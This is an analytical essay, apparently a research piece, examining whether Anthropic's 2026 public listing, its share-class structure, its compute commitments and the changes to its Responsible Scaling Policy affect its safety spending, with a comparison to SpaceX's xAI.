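The trust's powers aren't permanent either. Its designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders served as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

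According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust after the listing if they act together. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves for staff other than the co-founders. These shares carry no right to profits, and employees can vote with them only on certain matters.

It isn't obvious how the staff would vote in a dispute over safety. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know more about its models than any outside shareholder. But they also own ordinary shares, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money. Requiring their support makes it harder for the founders to remove an inconvenient trust, but the strength of that protection depends on how willing the staff are to lose money for it.

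The trustees may also hesitate to use their power. According to a legal paper discussed in Fortune (2026), the OpenAI directors who fired Altman harmed investors and their own mission, since he came back and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Trustees who dismissed Anthropic's directors could face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI, from employees who now own shares they can sell on a stock exchange.

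| Part of the structure | Who gains protection | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors who give up profit for the mission | Shareholders who might sue |
| Class T share | The three directors the trust elects, and partly the seventh | Founders and other shareholders |
| Class F share | The founders | Public shareholders |
| Class E shares | The trust | Founders acting without staff support |
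| Class N shares, which have almost no votes | The founders and the trust | Business partners such as Amazon and Google |

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example of the difference that public benefit status (the first row) can make. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. However, the listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic and offer little guide to how its directors will use that freedom.

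Anthropic's founders are much better protected from investors than the public is from the founders. The structure lets the founders spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but the trust has only limited power to resist if they want to spend less.

### What the founders stand to lose

The founders' votes far exceed their share of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly 10%. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still a majority of the general votes.

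A wide gap between votes and ownership could help safety spending, although it usually worries economists. At the listing price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by a fifth, a founder would lose $4 billion on paper, but only $800 million of that would be money they planned to keep, and the rest would come out of future donations. A founder who expects to do a lot of good with those donations might still care about the share price, but for less selfish reasons.

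The Class F share has no fixed end date and disappears only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so it could last for decades. Some studies find that the benefits of founder control fade within about ten years. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, in which technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by 19 percentage points in their first three years. But founders of promising companies can demand better terms, such as extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns.

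### Safety and profit in the prospectus

Anthropic defines its legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors have to balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but that doesn't require them to put safety first. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

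Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on building the best models. Mills reports that the company acknowledged the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. This admission is more useful than the general warnings about catastrophe because it describes a trade-off within the company's own business.

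Anthropic won't slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to let evaluators work inside the company, but it thinks the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", its proposal for controlling the speed of AI development, has to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, Anthropic's business plan also depends on AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, the founders' protection from shareholders won't do much to slow the company, because the founders believe it would lose to rivals if it slowed down.

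Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor place to look for that willingness, since the company was trying to attract buyers for its shares. But a company that seriously expected to give up large profits would also have had a legal reason to warn buyers clearly.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is better evidence, because it has already put business at risk. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August,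 but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute also complicates Anthropic's argument that safety attracts customers. In the prospectus, the company warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Usage limits can deter some customers even if they reassure others. Anthropic's refusal concerned the uses of AI, so it doesn't show that the company would give up the same revenue to pay for alignment research.

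Insurers may not put much pressure on labs to take precautions either, because they have little reason to demand precautions against a disaster they can't cover. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to show how much the company spends on safety. The Associated Press and Axios both examined its treatment of safety, and neither reported a safety budget. Even a published figure would need careful interpretation. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so some of its safety spending goes to computing power, which it also uses for everything else.

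Anthropic has committed shareholders' wealth to other public purposes. It placed the 846.8 million shares mentioned above, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, in a Public Benefit Fund. This costs shareholders money, but a promise to fund good causes doesn't increase the number of people checking whether the next model is safe.

### Operating results and paper losses

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because the company had become much more valuable. Almost 90% of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares it can claim rise in value to $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss but pays out no cash.

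The operating result, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, is a better measure of revenue pressure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter figures from an amended filing. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
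|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed the return to a loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than renting under a long contract, and $2.0 billion for matching donations. The donation expense used no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

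Stein's theory implies that a company about to sell shares should try to make its profits look good. Anthropic reported a loss seventeen days before it began trading, and it could have avoided the loss by renting fewer chips. This is weak evidence against it managing its profits for the sale. But its investors may have cared more about growth, as Aghion and Stein's model allows. Anthropic's growth had already slowed, and the extra chips helped it serve customers.

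### Bills that voting control can't remove

The founders can ignore shareholders, but they still have to meet the company's commitments to suppliers. By the time of its amended filing, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. Mills reports that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. Missing certain payments could also trigger defaults on other agreements.

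By a rough calculation, Anthropic could pay these bills for a few years without customers. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The listing added about $79 billion, and Google, Nvidia and five other partners had agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares. That makes about $236 billion. If the commitments fall evenly over ten years, they cost about $90 billion a year and the cash lasts just over two and a half years. If they fall evenly over twenty, it lasts a little more than five. The real schedule won't be even, and the calculation leaves out salaries and other costs.

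Anthropic could therefore afford to delay one model for six months, especially since it would keep selling the others, but not to stop growing for long. The studies of workplace injuries found more harm at companies with heavy debts, and fixed payments for chips resemble debt in this respect. These payments probably put more pressure on Anthropic's safety work than its new shareholders do, since the shareholders can't vote the founders out.

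The listing may have made Anthropic more independent in one way. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued that selling shares to the public would reduce the company's reliance on large technology companies such as Google and Amazon. It does reduce that reliance for funding, but not for chips, and Google's commitment grew by almost $7 billion between the first filing and the amended one a week later.

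Even with voting control, the founders also have reason to care about the share price. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computing power, and it may have to sell more shares to pay for it. In Stein's model, that prospect is enough to distort its decisions now. A falling share price would also make it harder to keep staff whose pay depends on it.

### SpaceX and control by one founder

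SpaceX used a simpler arrangement: before its listing, Weinberg reports, it adopted two classes of shares and gave Musk the class with extra votes. Musk's control insulates xAI from public shareholders much as the Class F share insulates Anthropic's founders, but it depends on one person's judgement. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders would normally have to change their minds about safety before the Class F vote changed.

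The two labs are a useful comparison because their safety records differ greatly even though their founders have similar protection from investors. Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, while xAI received a failing grade and had no papers in the institute's count of safety research. This evidence dates from before or around SpaceX's listing, so public shareholders can't have caused the difference.

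Founder control at xAI has evidently not been enough to produce much visible safety work, though it would let Musk expand the safety team at any time without persuading other shareholders. This fits Jensen's view that insulated companies follow the tastes of the people in charge, but two companies can't prove it. Musk has spoken about the dangers of AI for longer than most founders, so a founder's statements about safety may be a poor guide to how much safety work the founder will fund.

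xAI also makes up only part of SpaceX. Income from rockets and satellites can pay for AI research in a bad year, which Anthropic's business can't do. But investors who bought SpaceX for its rockets may have little patience with large losses on AI, and a safety team that brings in no revenue would be an easy thing for them to question. Musk's votes mean he wouldn't have to listen.

### Changes to Anthropic's safety policy

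Pressure on a lab can build long before it lists. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the protections the company considers necessary as its models become more dangerous. It originally committed the company to pause if those protections fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The new version replaced it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases.

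The essay describes this as the latest step in a gradual retreat. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, and to 1.7 a year later. The essay stresses that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step, and that the company raised $30 billion in the same month it dropped the pause.

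The link with valuation is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any change to the policy, in either direction, would have come at a higher valuation than the previous change did. The February fundraising is a closer match in timing, but the company also released models and faced new competitors that month.

Anthropic gave a different reason. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This explanation is convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, but other labs' behaviour supports it. Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, even though both had profitable parent businesses. Competition explains all three retreats better than Anthropic's need for money does.

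In February, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its most expensive safety promise, even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust already insulated its directors from investors. The trustees may have agreed with the decision.

The policy may face another test soon. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in the amended filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. That would trigger extra safety requirements when the company has new shareholders and huge computing bills.

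### A resignation before the listing

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before the policy changed. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that staff faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He also warned that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He planned to leave the field and study poetry.

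People who resign can be valuable witnesses because they have seen decisions that outsiders can't. They often give up money by leaving, so they are less likely to be exaggerating for gain. But they are the people who disagreed most, or were most tired, and colleagues who agreed with the company's decisions had no reason to write a letter. Those who stay have shares that could lose value if they complain, so their silence isn't reliable evidence either.

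Sharma's letter supports the claim that people at Anthropic felt pressure, but it doesn't show that safety spending fell, because he named no project that lost its funding and no model that the company released too early. He also didn't say the pressure came from investors. A former employee's account of a specific refused request for computing power, like the accounts Kahn's sources at OpenAI gave, would be much more informative.

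If Anthropic held back a finished model, it would lose revenue while continuing to pay for computing. Such a decision would therefore also be unusually good evidence that safety can still override commercial pressure there.

### Too early to see an effect

By 5 December, Anthropic had been listed for sixteen days and hadn't published a quarterly report since listing. Any safety research it published in that time began long before the listing. Bernstein needed five years of patents after each listing to measure the fall in quality. Companies usually stop employees from selling shares for the first few months after listing, so if safety researchers do become rich and leave, most will probably leave after that.

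Anthropic's share price can't show what happens to its safety budget, because a rise could mean that investors expect the company to sell more, cut costs or avoid accidents. Investor pressure may also take time to build. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Fortune that turmoil at Nvidia could bring "much tougher questions" once Anthropic starts reporting quarterly results.

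Those reports could also help outsiders. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more information now that investors can question it regularly. At other companies, attention from analysts was associated with fewer workplace injuries. An analyst who asked every quarter how much computing power goes to alignment research might eventually get a figure that no law requires companies to disclose.

OpenAI could provide a comparison because it hasn't listed yet. It had filed draft papers confidentially by June 2026, and Axios then thought it would probably publish them before Anthropic set its price. By late October, Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, put OpenAI's listing in 2027. So for some months, only one of the two largest independent labs will have public shareholders.

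The comparison will still be difficult because OpenAI is already preparing to sell shares and may face much of the same pressure before it lists. OpenAI's non-profit foundation also appoints all of its directors. Anthropic and SpaceX chose when to go public, whereas in Bernstein's study a sudden market fall upset some firms' plans to list. It would be more useful to track each lab's safety staff, computing power and delayed releases from before its listing to several years afterwards, but neither company has published the starting figures.
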